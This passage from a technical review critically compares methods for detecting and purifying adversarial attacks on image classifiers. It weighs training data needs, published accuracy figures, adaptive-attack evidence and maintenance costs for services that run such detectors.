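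This subtraction is crude, and the averages obscure large differences between attacks. The method of Bana and colleagues lost 24.4 points on BIM and 23.3 on DeepFool, about twice its loss on clean pictures, but only 3.5 on SSAH. Unseen attacks may therefore have caused substantial losses in some cases, but the comparison can't show that they generally cause a loss of 11 to 15.5 points.

The five supervised results also aren't independent, because every method used the same generated images. One unlucky choice of training attack could lower all five scores. The paper doesn't report repeating the test with other training attacks.

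### The falls don't follow the use of labels

SSAE lost 11.0 points and sim-DNN lost 13.6, although SSAE appears to learn only from normal images and sim-DNN may do so too. If dependence on labelled attacks caused the falls, only methods that learn from such labels should have lost points. For a method trained on no attacks, the attacks in both tests are unseen, so its scores should be similar.

Li and colleagues criticise DRR and SimCat for relying on labels in training, and describe DRR as using labels and features from clean and adversarial images. Yet DRR lost only 0.3 points and SimCat 1.6. On attacked images alone, DRR and Li and colleagues' own recoverer both average 68.4% in the unseen test, and DRR scores higher on PGD, BIM and JSMA.

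The results for DINOv2 and the other four general image models don't show whether self-supervision protects a model that does learn from attacks. These five learned their features from ordinary pictures, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they turned those features into repaired images. If that step used no attacked images, there were no training attacks to change, so the two tests repeat the same experiment and we would expect a change close to zero.

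A supervised model could have the same advantage, because a classifier trained on ordinary photographs with class labels also learns its features without attacks. Li and colleagues' comparison changes the network, the pre-training, the purpose of the method and the use of labels all at once. To test the role of labels alone, they could have trained one network twice on the same attacked images, once with the clean partners and once without, and compared how much each version lost.

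### Which pictures did the supervised methods train on?

Li and colleagues write that the rival methods used the same data as their own. Their recoverer learns what clean pictures look like from 10,000 COCO photographs and learns about attacks from 40,000 altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Their method is designed for such unpaired images, but a recoverer that learns from pairs would need the clean original of each altered CIFAR-10 picture.

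Taking the instruction literally would be worse for a detector, because every clean training example would come from COCO and every attacked one from CIFAR-10. The detector could score perfectly in training just by telling the two datasets apart, and would then have learned nothing useful for distinguishing clean ImageNet-R images from attacked ones. Li and colleagues probably gave the supervised methods matching clean and attacked images, but the paper doesn't describe this step.

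The paper also includes a test that better separates the effect of a new attack from that of a new dataset. A bar chart compares results on a seen attack and seen dataset with results when only the attack or only the dataset is unseen. Li and colleagues again report larger falls for supervised methods, but attribute the lower scores in unfamiliar conditions primarily to differences between the datasets. If they are right, more varied training images could help more than a method that avoids attack labels.

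### The fuzzy detector gives two different answers

The recovery paper lists the fuzzy decoder among the methods limited by their need for labelled data, but leaves it out of the comparison. The two fuzzy-detector papers report conflicting results for the decoder on unseen attacks.

In the 2023 paper, Li and colleagues used three attacks, FGSM, PGD and SSAH, and tested each detector on one it hadn't trained on. The best fuzzy detector lost 1.1 points on average across the four datasets, about as much as the published spread of its individual scores. All 12 scores fell, so this small loss is probably real. The detector's scores on clean images fell by 0.9 points.

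Three of the rival detectors also appear in the recovery comparison. The table shows how many points each lost on ImageNet-R, averaged over the same three attacks.

| Method | Loss in detection, 2023 | Loss in recovery, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DTBA | 1.6 | 12.0 |
| ESMAF | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| sim-DNN | 1.5 | 14.6 |

The same team therefore found that these methods lost about two points on an unseen attack in one paper and more than twelve in another. The tasks differ, since detection needs a yes-or-no answer and recovery needs a whole picture. The 2023 detectors also trained on random attack strengths, which may have prepared them better. For a builder, the most useful difference is the dataset. The 2023 paper describes no change of dataset for its test, while the recovery losses in this table all come from tests on new pictures. An unseen attack may do little harm on familiar pictures and much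 more on unfamiliar ones, as it did with detector A. The recovery paper's bar chart could help to check this because it includes an unseen attack on a seen dataset, but Li and colleagues give no figures for that case when they discuss the chart.

The 2024 fuzzy paper reports a much larger fall. The detector averages 88.6% in the main comparison, which includes clean images, and 73.4% when both the attack and the dataset are new. For the second test, Li and colleagues also cut the training images from 50,000 per dataset to 5,000, so we can't tell from these scores whether the new attack, the new images or the smaller training set caused the fall.

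The rival detectors' scores are another reason for doubt. The table shows each detector's average score on attacked images in the main comparison alongside its score in the harder test.

| Detector | Seen attacks and datasets | Unseen attacks and datasets, less training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy detector | 87.8% | 73.4% |
| AAE, an adversarial autoencoder | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| MH-UI, which combines several prediction layers | 63.3% | 63.8% |
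| DTBA | 51.6% | 60.4% |
| SAC, designed to find adversarial patches | 35.0% | 50.7% |
| MADM, an older fuzzy system | 34.9% | 65.6% |

A detector's score shouldn't nearly double when it is trained on a tenth of the images and tested on unfamiliar attacks and pictures. The second test may also count clean images, which would raise the score of a detector that misses most attacks. Whatever the reason, the two columns probably don't measure the same thing, so the fuzzy detector's 14-point fall is also uncertain. Li and colleagues write that its performance tends to fall less than that of earlier models, but on these averages it fell the most.

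The paper also reports tests on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, for detectors trained on 50,000 ImageNet-R pictures. The fuzzy detector scored 73.3% and AAE 73.1%. In the heaviest simulated fog, they scored 72.5% and 71.1%. The fog results are easier to interpret than the other transfer results because the scenes are still streets and the training set is the same. They suggest that fog lowers the fuzzy detector's score by less than a percentage point. But the paper doesn't name the attack used on these street scenes, so the 73.3% score can't be used to work out how much accuracy the detector lost in moving from ImageNet-R to Cityscapes.

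### How much does training on an attack help?

A detector can be trained on clean images alone, so building the same detector with and without attacked images is one way to measure how much they help. Goibert and colleagues did this for LID, for a Mahalanobis detector and for their own method.

The method treats the target model as a graph, with neurons as points and connections as links. For each image, the strength of a link is the absolute value of its weight times the output of the neuron it starts from. The method keeps only the links whose weights grew least in training, on the theory that clean images barely use these links and attacked ones do. It then adds the links back, strongest first, and records in a persistence diagram when separate groups of neurons appear and when they merge.

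In the supervised version of each detector, an SVM trains on clean and attacked images. In the unsupervised version, a one-class SVM learns the usual range of clean images and flags anything outside it. The table shows the detectors' AUC on PGD attacks of strength 0.01 against a ResNet that classifies house numbers.

| Features | Trained with attacked images | Trained on clean images only | Difference |
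|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence diagram | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.011 |
| LID | 0.835 | 0.776 | 0.059 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.772 | 0.712 | 0.060 |

Knowing the attack in advance raised the scores of LID and the Mahalanobis detector by about 0.06, and raised the persistence diagrams' score very little. Goibert and colleagues argue that supervised scores give "a false sense of security", because a defender can't know which attack is coming. Their results partly support this, since the supervised LID detector had an advantage on PGD that might not hold against another attack. But they didn't train a detector on one attack and test it on a different one, so the table doesn't show how much of the advantage would disappear, or whether the supervised detector would fall below the unsupervised one. The table also covers only one dataset, one network and one attack setting, and the 80% confidence intervals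 for the two LID scores overlap slightly.

An attack that fools a network hardened by adversarial training is likely to differ from the usual ones. When the unsupervised detectors were tested on such networks, the persistence-diagram detector did almost as well as before, while the performance of LID and the Mahalanobis detector changed more. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, persistence diagrams and LID could barely separate clean images from those made with CW or Boundary, a black-box attack. So training without attacked images avoids dependence on a particular attack, but it doesn't ensure that the detector will work on a harder task.

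### When an unseen attack is easier

An unseen attack can be easier to detect than the one in the training data. Li and Li trained their cascade on L-BFGS images and tested it on images made by an evolutionary algorithm. For AlexNet, its accuracy was 97.3% on the evolved images and 83.4% on L-BFGS images. The evolved images fool a network but look like abstract patterns or noise to a person. Their filter statistics differ so much from those of photographs that three layers were enough to identify them.

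This shows transfer between two very different algorithms, but it is poor evidence that the cascade would detect another faint attack, which would leave the picture looking like a photograph. Li and Li also report an AUC above 90% for DeepFool images on a ResNet, but they trained a new cascade on DeepFool images for that test, so it did not measure transfer to a new attack.

*FeatureLens* uses a more demanding test, training on each of four attacks in turn and testing on the others. Yang and colleagues report that the best version averaged 95.22% accuracy over 16 pairings of training and test data. Four attacks give only 12 pairings of different attacks, so the other four probably use the paper's mixed test set. If that set includes the attack used in training, those four results don't strictly test detection of an unseen attack. The average also includes pairings of FGSM and PGD, which are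 closely related. Even so, this supervised detector kept most of its accuracy, which suggests that training on labelled attacks doesn't necessarily lead to large losses on new ones.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) give similar evidence in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. Their supervised detector uses a vision-language model, which compares images with written descriptions. It measures how an image's match to a fixed set of general descriptions differs from the usual pattern for clean images, and how much the matches change when the image is altered slightly. They train a small network on these measurements with attack labels, and report that the detector "retains substantial performance" on attacks outside its training data. The vision-language model stays fixed, so the detector has far fewer weights that could adapt to the peculiarities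 of one attack.

### Changing the target model

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) separates the effect of changing the attack from the effect of changing the target model. It trains detectors on two gradient attacks against a ResNet-18, then tests them on other attacks, first against the same ResNet and then against a different classifier, FourierNet. The table shows the results for the attack the paper labels SQ, probably the black-box Square Attack. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates, assuming half the test images were clean, which fits the published precision figures.

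| Detector | Detection, ResNet | Detection, FourierNet | False alarms, ResNet | False alarms, FourierNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own | 98% | 93% | 11% | 19% |
| MD, probably Mahalanobis distance | 85% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| FS, probably feature squeezing | 99% | 98% | 10% | 44% |

The attack was already new to the detectors in the ResNet test, so the further loss comes mainly from the new classifier. Of the two older detectors, MD still passed most clean images but missed nearly every attack, while FS still caught attacks but flagged almost half the clean images. Accuracy fell from 88% to 51% for MD and from 94.5% to 77% for FS, but these figures don't show that the two detectors made different kinds of error.

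A builder could try to fix FS by setting a new threshold on clean images classified by FourierNet. That wouldn't be enough for MD, because its scores no longer separate clean and adversarial images at its old threshold. If MD is a Mahalanobis detector, the builder would first need to recalculate the class means and covariance from FourierNet's activations. The published accuracy figures are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test images. With so few images, chance could easily move a rate by several points, but not from 85% to 10%.

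*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) aims to reuse an attack detector with a new classifier. It compresses activations from four stages of the old classifier and trains a network to detect attacks from the relationships between those stages. It then keeps that network fixed and trains only a small adapter, which corrects the new classifier's activations so that the old detector can use them.

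The tests covered transfers between two sizes of ResNet and from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, on three datasets. The adapted detector had a higher overall AUC than a new detector trained from scratch. The advantage was largest between different families of network and when there was plenty of data for adaptation. With the least data, training from scratch remained competitive. The method may therefore help least when there are very few attacked images for the new classifier, which is when there is most reason to reuse the old detector.

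The comparison may also favour reuse, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave the new detector the same training time as the adapter. A detector learning from scratch could need longer than an adapter attached to a trained detector. On CIFAR-10, each was trained for five rounds of at most 20 batches, or up to 12,800 clean images and their attacked versions. Reuse also adds computation, because the system must pass every incoming image through both the old classifier and the new one.

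The method still needs images labelled as clean or attacked. Adaptation uses clean images and attacked versions of them, made against the new classifier. An owner with access to the classifier's gradients can generate the attacked images. The shop that pays a vendor for each prediction can't generate them directly, and it can't read the activations that the adapter needs.

### Adaptive attacks

A real attacker can choose the attack that works best against a detector, but the usual test of an unseen attack assumes that the attack was chosen without regard to the defence. Suppose a detector catches 90% of images from six attacks and 10% from a seventh. Its average across the seven attacks is 79%, but it will catch only 10% of the images from an attacker who knows its weakness and uses the seventh.

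An adaptive attack is even harder to defend against, because the attacker designs it to defeat that particular defence. It doesn't have to resemble any attack in the training data or on a tester's list. If the defender retrains the system on examples of it, the attacker can adapt again. Labelling more attacks can therefore help against known algorithms, but it can't by itself show whether a defence is secure.

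Many defences have failed this way in published evaluations. In a 2017 paper that Goibert and colleagues cite, Carlini and Wagner reported bypassing ten detection methods. Athalye and Carlini also defeated Liao and colleagues' recoverer. Vashagh and Razavi-Far write in *GraphRectify* that adaptive attacks can often get past detectors that seemed reliable in ordinary tests, so all four attacks in their final evaluation are designed to fool the detector and the classifier together.

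Passing one adaptive test shows only that one attempt failed. LID, for example, withstood the adaptive attack that Ma and colleagues tried, but not the transferred images that Lu and colleagues used.

Training without labels doesn't protect a defence from adaptive attacks. The attacker needs to know how the finished system responds, and it matters little whether it learned from pairs, attack labels or clean images alone. An unsupervised detector may avoid overfitting to FGSM but still have a weakness that a determined attacker can find.

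The papers that make the case about labels report no adaptive tests of the three methods that Li and colleagues single out. DTBA began as an attack on radio classifiers, so its original design contains no defence to test. In the recovery comparison, Li and colleagues tested their adapted version of DTBA and the method of Bana and colleagues only against the seven standard attacks. Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2024 paper on the fuzzy detector reports an attack aimed at the detector. Li and colleagues don't report an attack aimed at their own recoverer either, so their results can't show whether training without pairs makes a defence harder to defeat.

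## Choosing a method when labelled attacks are scarce

A photo-upload service can't get labelled attacks from its unsorted uploads, but it can generate them if it owns its classifier. It has to keep generating them as long as it uses a supervised detector, because the classifier, the users' pictures and the known attacks all change.

### A year of upkeep

In this invented example, the service trains a detector on its classifier's activations, using 10,000 clean pictures and four attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW). It updates the classifier every three months. In May it decides to cover a newly published attack. In September it starts accepting scanned documents and adds 5,000 of them to its clean pictures.

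| Month | Event | Attacked images to make |
|---|---|---|
| January | New classifier | 4 × 10,000 = 40,000 |
| April | New classifier | 4 × 10,000 = 40,000 |
| May | New attack | 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 |
| July | New classifier | 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 |
| September | Scanned documents | 5 × 5,000 = 25,000 |
| October | New classifier | 5 × 15,000 = 75,000 |

At each update, engineers also retrain the detector, set a new threshold on clean pictures and test it on pictures they kept out of training. They make 240,000 attacked images over the year. The October update requires nearly twice as many as the January one because each added attack or kind of picture increases the number of images needed for every later update.

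Computing costs little, because a graphics processor that calculates 500 image gradients a second would need about 18 hours for the whole year, at 100 gradient steps per picture for the new attack. Staff time probably costs more, since the six rounds would take 18 working days if each takes three.

There are also gaps in protection. Engineers can't attack the new classifier until they finish training it, so they must either delay its release or run it for a few days with a detector built for the old one. The detector may also miss the new attack until the May round is complete.

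Between rounds, the service can run 10,000 trusted clean pictures through the detector each month. If the threshold is set for a 1% false alarm rate, about 100 should trigger an alarm, and chance will rarely move the measured rate by more than 0.2 percentage points. This check needs no attack labels, but it doesn't measure whether the detector still catches attacks.

Supervised training still makes sense for an owner who controls the classifier, seldom changes it and knows roughly which attacks to expect. A factory that inspects parts with a fixed camera and updates its classifier once a year might need only one or two rounds of training. A shop that pays a vendor for each classification is in a much worse position, because the vendor can change the model without notice.

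### Training a recoverer without pairs

Li and colleagues build their unpaired recoverer from two autoencoders. The first trains on clean images alone, with the loss

L_clean = ‖x − D_c(E_c(x))‖² + 0.001 · KL

The encoder E_c compresses the image x into a short description, and the decoder D_c redraws the image from it. The KL term keeps the descriptions close to a normal distribution centred on zero. After 700 passes through the clean images, Li and colleagues freeze this autoencoder and train a second one, with encoder E_a and decoder D_a, on attacked images. Each attacked image x' goes through four steps:

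1. The new encoder compresses it: z = E_a(x').
2. The frozen decoder draws a picture from the description: c = D_c(z).
3. The frozen encoder compresses that picture: ẑ = E_c(c).
4. The new decoder tries to redraw the attacked image: r = D_a(ẑ).

The loss for the second autoencoder is

L_attacked = ‖x' − r‖² + ‖z − ẑ‖² + 0.001 · KL

The first two terms form the cycle loss. They are small if the attacked image and its description both pass through the clean autoencoder with little change. In use, the system keeps only the new encoder and the frozen decoder, and c is the recovered image.

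A decoder trained only on clean pictures is expected to draw a clean picture, but the loss never compares c with a clean original. The first term of the loss slightly favours keeping the perturbation, because the new decoder must reproduce it to redraw x' exactly and gets all its information about the image from c. This effect is weak for faint attacks such as FGSM at 0.008. Losing a BIM perturbation of 0.03 can add about 14 times as much squared error, so the network can reduce the loss more by hiding traces of that attack in c.

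The clean images come from COCO and the attacked images from CIFAR-10, so the two sets also differ in subject and resolution. Neither loss distinguishes these differences from the ones caused by the attack.

The second stage still needs images known to be attacked. If an operator trained it on unsorted traffic in which one upload in 1,000 is attacked, a set of 40,000 images would contain only about 40 attacked ones, and the network would mostly learn to redraw clean images.

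Li and colleagues point out that the clean autoencoder is reusable, so only the second stage needs retraining when the attacks change. The main weakness is the evidence for this design, because the published scores use the unclear pixel measure instead of a classifier's accuracy on the recovered pictures.

### Learning features from clean images

For detection, Li and colleagues trained an encoder on 50,000 unlabelled clean images from ImageNet. The training is self-supervised, which here means that the correct answers come from the images themselves. The program alters each image in two ways, for example by changing its colours or its geometry, and the encoder learns to recognise that both versions came from the same image. If u and v are the features of the two versions, scaled to length 1, the loss is

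L = −log [ exp(u · v / 0.1) / Σ exp(u_b · v / 0.1) ]

The sum runs over every image b in the batch, including the matching one. Suppose the batch holds two images and the matching features have a similarity u · v of 0.9. If the other image's similarity is 0.5, the loss is 0.02. At 0.8 the loss rises to 0.31, so training pushes the two images' features apart. For each image, the program picks the pair of alterations that makes this loss largest.

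Two more losses organise the features. One pulls each image towards a prototype, a typical image from a dense part of the data. The other uses a store of recent features to keep images with the same prototype distinguishable. On ImageNet-R, the encoder without the three losses passed 60.1% of clean images and caught 52.3% of attacked ones. With them, it passed 93.8% and caught 86.8%. The largest version takes 10.1 milliseconds per image.

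The trained encoder gives each image 128 numerical features, but Li and colleagues don't describe how the detector uses them to decide whether an image is clean or attacked. It could flag images whose features lie far from those of clean images, with a threshold set on clean images alone. It could also use a small classifier trained on labelled attacks, in which case the method would still need attack labels. An operator can't work out how much upkeep the detector needs without knowing which approach it uses.

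An encoder trained to give the same features to a picture and its altered version may also ignore a small adversarial change, which would leave nothing to detect. The published scores suggest that this didn't happen on the seven attacks tested, but an attacker could look for perturbations that the encoder does ignore.

The detector's advantage over supervised training depends on where the operator's images come from. After training on ILSVRC, the detector caught 90.5% of attacked ILSVRC images, while the supervised version of DTBA caught 90.3%. On CIFAR-100, which neither had trained on, the detector caught 87.0% and DTBA caught 78.2%. If these results hold elsewhere, a service that trains on its own images would gain little detection accuracy by switching from supervised training, though it might save the work of making attacks. The adaptation of DTBA is unexplained, which limits this comparison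 too.

### Adding a few labelled attacks

A service that has confirmed a few hundred real attacks may not have enough to train a deep network, but it can train a much smaller model on features that another network has already learned. SimCat, by Moayeri and Feizi, works this way. According to Li and colleagues, it uses a linear model on the output of a self-supervised encoder.

A linear model that uses the 2,048 features from a standard ResNet-50 to classify images as attacked or clean has 2,049 numbers to learn, one weight per feature plus a bias, compared with tens of millions in the encoder. It needs attack labels but not the clean original of each attacked image, so the service can train it on attacks found in its own traffic, even if it doesn't know which algorithm made them. This partly answers the objection that a supervised method can't learn from the attacked images it records, though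 someone still has to find and confirm those images.

Li and colleagues re-ran SimCat alongside their own detector, at a similar speed of 7.2 milliseconds per image.

| Test images | SimCat, clean images passed | SimCat, attacked images caught | Li and colleagues' detector, attacked images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 85.1% | 72.9% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 77.3% | 89.0% |
| COCO | 82.6% | 70.1% | 85.6% |

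These figures imply that SimCat flagged 12% to 17% of clean images, far too many for a service where attacks are rare. They also don't show how well it works with few labels, because the paper doesn't give the number of labelled images used in the re-run.

An operator with 200 confirmed attacks would also have to keep some for testing. If 100 are kept and the detector catches 73, the true detection rate could easily be nine points higher or lower. Attacks from the same day or the same account may be nearly identical, so it is safer not to split such a group between training and testing.

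### Spreading the classes apart

Another approach keeps the target model's own activations but reshapes them without using attacked images. *Pulling Back the Curtain* calls its version U-CAN, for contrastive auxiliary networks. The target model stays frozen, and a small network attached to each of several layers does the following:

1. It combines the layer's channels and averages them over the picture.
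2. It scales the result to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere.
3. It compares the result with a learned centre for each class, using the angle between them.

During training, the loss adds a margin to the angle between an image and the centre of its own class. With a margin of 30°, an image 20° from its centre has the same loss as if it were 50° away. The network therefore has to pack each class tightly and leave gaps between classes. An attack moves an image from one class towards another, so the attacked image should land in a gap.

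A separate detector makes the final decision from these features. The paper tries two detectors that learn from clean images. DKNN uses an image's nearest clean neighbours, and DNR trains extra classifiers on the later layers. U-CAN therefore needs clean images and, usually, their class labels.

The table gives F1 scores, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are real and R is the detection rate. Each score is an average over three datasets and three target models, for perturbations of up to 8 levels. AutoAttack is a package that runs several attacks and is widely used to test defences.

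| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 84.4% | 90.9% | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| DNR | 68.9% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| DNR on U-CAN features | 79.7% | 95.1% | 88.3% | 85.8% |

F1 makes weak detectors look better than they are. If half the test images are attacked, a program that flags every image has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 67%. DNR alone scored barely higher than that on FGSM. Adding U-CAN raised DNR's average on every attack, but not in every case. On a six-class subset of ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it lowered DNR's score against AutoAttack from 99.4% to 92.6%.

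The bigger problem is that the researchers chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each combination of detector, attack, target model and dataset, which requires labelled examples of the attack being tested. An operator who trains on clean images because labelled attacks are scarce can't do this. They could instead choose a threshold that gives a set false alarm rate on clean images, but they couldn't tell from the published F1 scores how many attacks the detector would then catch.

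*Pulling Back the Curtain* describes the training as time-consuming. The auxiliary networks trained for up to 1,500 passes through the data, compared with 250 for the classifiers, and they need retraining whenever the classifier's internal features change. The paper also reports no test against an attacker who knows about the detector.

### Checking how well an autoencoder redraws the image

An autoencoder trained on clean images should reconstruct clean images well and attacked ones badly. MagNet, which Meng and Chen presented in 2017, flags an image if its reconstruction differs too much from the input. It also compares the classifier's outputs for the two versions, and passes the reconstruction to the classifier if neither check flags the image.

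This check works badly on small perturbations. Suppose the autoencoder removes the perturbation completely and makes its usual errors on the rest of the picture. If those errors are unrelated to the perturbation, the two squared errors add up. With a usual error of 0.0005, an FGSM perturbation of 32 levels raises the total to about 0.016, which is easy to detect. A perturbation of 2 levels raises it to 0.00056, well within the normal variation between pictures. *Nowhere to Hide* reports a similarly steep drop for MagNet, which caught 100% of FGSM images at 32 levels but only 3% at 16.

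The detector in *Nowhere to Hide* therefore uses both signals together:

1. Measure the squared error between the image and its redrawn version.
2. Measure how much the classifier's answer changes between them.
3. Pass the two numbers to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that it can separate from the rest in only a few splits.

The autoencoder has just 40,451 parameters, and the isolation forest trains on pairs of numbers from 400 clean images. On CIFAR-10, the system detected an average of 94% of attacked images with a 10% false alarm rate, taking 0.2 seconds per image.

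On ImageNet, the detector caught 82% of attacked images, but it also flagged 28% of clean ones. That false alarm rate was nearly triple the rate on smaller, less varied images, even though the researchers had trained a new autoencoder for ImageNet. The paper doesn't report the 28%, but it can be calculated from other figures. In a test with 50 attacked and 50 clean images, the detector caught every attacked image and 78.1% of its alarms were real, so it raised 64 alarms, 14 of them false. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

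*DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) uses the target model's feature-extraction layers as the encoder and attaches a decoder to them, so a perturbation that disturbs the classifier's features also spoils the reconstructed image. On MNIST, FGSM with a strength of 0.3 moved these features by an average distance of 103, while random noise of the same strength moved them by 36.

In DAFAR, a second autoencoder learns what reconstruction errors on clean images usually look like and gives each new error image an anomaly score. DAFAR rejects inputs with high scores and sends reconstructions of the rest back to the classifier. Reconstruction may remove perturbations too weak to trigger the detector.

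Liu and colleagues train DAFAR's decoder and classifier together, with a loss that adds the redrawing error to the classification error. This training shapes the classifier's weights, although they describe the decoder as a plug-in that leaves the classifier unmodified. Someone who already has a trained classifier would have to retrain it, or freeze it and train only the decoder, an option the paper doesn't test. Neither option needs attacked images, though the joint training uses class labels.

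The threshold shows why a method trained on clean images still needs work on each new dataset. It was 23.3 for MNIST and 230.1 for CIFAR-10, so anyone who carried the MNIST value over would probably flag nearly every CIFAR-10 image. Liu and colleagues print the formula as

threshold = average score + z · σ / n

where σ is the spread of the clean scores, n is the number of clean images, and z is 3 for MNIST and 2 for CIFAR-10. With tens of thousands of images, σ / n is almost zero, so the threshold would sit at the average and flag about half the clean images. The reported false alarm rates are 0.16% and 3.49%. For normally distributed scores, thresholds of 3σ and 2σ above the average would give 0.13% and 2.3%, so Liu and colleagues almost certainly didn't divide by n.

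With these thresholds, DAFAR detected every FGSM image on MNIST but missed some of the weakest attacks on CIFAR-10. Both datasets contain only small images, and the tests mainly covered attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures. To purify an image, the system first adds noise to it:

x_t = √ᾱ · x' + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise

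Here ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. At ᾱ = 0.9, a perturbation of 0.03 shrinks to 0.028 and is hidden by the random noise, which has a typical size of 0.32. The diffusion model then removes the noise in several steps and should leave an image without the perturbation. It is trained on clean images alone, and a pretrained model may be enough if it was trained on similar images.

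Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys details that the classifier uses. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) adds more noise to regions where the size of the classifier's activations exceeds a threshold. These regions get a noise level of 0.2, and the rest of the picture gets 0.05. The diffusion model cleans the noisier regions first and then the whole picture. The paper describes this step correctly in its text, but its printed formula swaps the two regions.

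The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. The first three rows come from an earlier method by Nie and colleagues that adds the same amount of noise everywhere.

| Purification | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, level 0.2 | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| Uniform noise, level 0.3 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Uniform noise, level 0.4 | 61.7% | 41.7% |
| *Divide and Conquer* | 74.5% | 60.1% |

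The diffusion model needs no attacked images, but choosing a good noise level requires them. An operator who tuned the uniform method on clean images alone would choose level 0.2 and score nearly eight points lower under attack than with level 0.3. The newer method has two noise levels and an attention threshold to tune.

These are adaptive tests, in which the attack follows gradients through the purification and averages over its random noise. They are harder than the tests of the other methods here, but the result still depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8 levels, the purified classifier was right on 80.5% of images under AutoAttack but only 59.4% under PGD, so an attacker would choose PGD. One adversarially trained classifier in the same comparison scored 63.4% under AutoAttack and 65.9% under PGD. Its worst result was four points better, but it was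 less accurate on clean images, at 88.5% compared with 93.2%. The purification tests used 512 images, so sampling error alone could account for the four-point gap.

The main obstacle to purification is its speed. Purifying one 32 × 32 image took 7 seconds, down from 64 before the researchers simplified the process. At 7 seconds each, 100,000 uploads would take more than eight days on one processor. Processing images in batches would help, but most services handle larger images, which would take longer. Purifying only the uploads flagged by a detector would cut the time to about 12 hours if it flagged 6% of them, but any attacks it missed would not be purified.

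A new kind of image can also require a new diffusion model. The researchers had to train one for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where accuracy was 90.0% on clean images and 62.5% under attack.

### Evidence of use in working products

The papers that propose these methods report only laboratory tests on standard image collections, not use in a working product. Some have co-authors in industry, which shows commercial interest. Two people who worked on DAFAR were at Huawei, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for mobile software because it adds little memory use and delay. *Pulling Back the Curtain* has co-authors at DeepKeep, an AI-security company, and *Divide and Conquer* has two at Tencent.

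The evidence from robotics is no better. Sharawy and colleagues present their supervised detector as protection for robots, but they tested it on stored images and don't describe a trial on a robot. Companies may use detectors without saying so, since secrecy makes adaptive attacks harder. The lack of published deployments is therefore only weak evidence that nobody uses them, but it leaves operators without published figures for false alarms, missed attacks or maintenance costs in service.

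The table compares the options on the data and upkeep they require. The scores come from different tests and don't rank the methods.

| Method | Data needed | What triggers retraining | Running cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised detector on the classifier's activations | Clean and attacked images with attack labels | New classifier, attack or kind of picture | Usually a small model beside the classifier | Mahalanobis detector: 95.8% of CW images caught at 5% false alarms on CIFAR-10 |
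| Two-stage autoencoder | Clean images and unpaired images known to be attacked | New attack (second stage only) or kind of picture | One encoder and one decoder; no published timing | 70.8% on unseen attacks by an unclear pixel measure |
| Self-supervised detector | Clean images; perhaps labelled attacks for the decision rule | New kind of picture | 10.1 ms per image | 86.8% of attacks caught and 93.8% of clean images passed on ImageNet-R |
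| SimCat | A ready-made encoder and some labelled attacks | New attack (linear model only) | 7.2 ms per image | 72.9% of attacks caught and 85.1% of clean images passed on ImageNet-R |
| U-CAN with DNR | Clean images with class labels; labelled attacks for the published thresholds | New classifier | Up to 16 small networks plus DNR's classifiers | Average F1 of 85.8% against AutoAttack |
| Autoencoder with isolation forest | Clean images | New classifier or kind of picture | 0.2 s per CIFAR-10 image | 94% caught at 10% false alarms on CIFAR-10; 82% at about 28% on ImageNet |
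| DAFAR | Clean images with class labels | New classifier or kind of picture | One decoder, an optional small autoencoder and a second classification | All FGSM images caught on MNIST at 0.16% false alarms |
| Diffusion purification | Clean images or a ready-made diffusion model; attacks for tuning | New kind of picture | 7 s per 32 × 32 image | 59.4% accuracy under adaptive PGD on CIFAR-10 |
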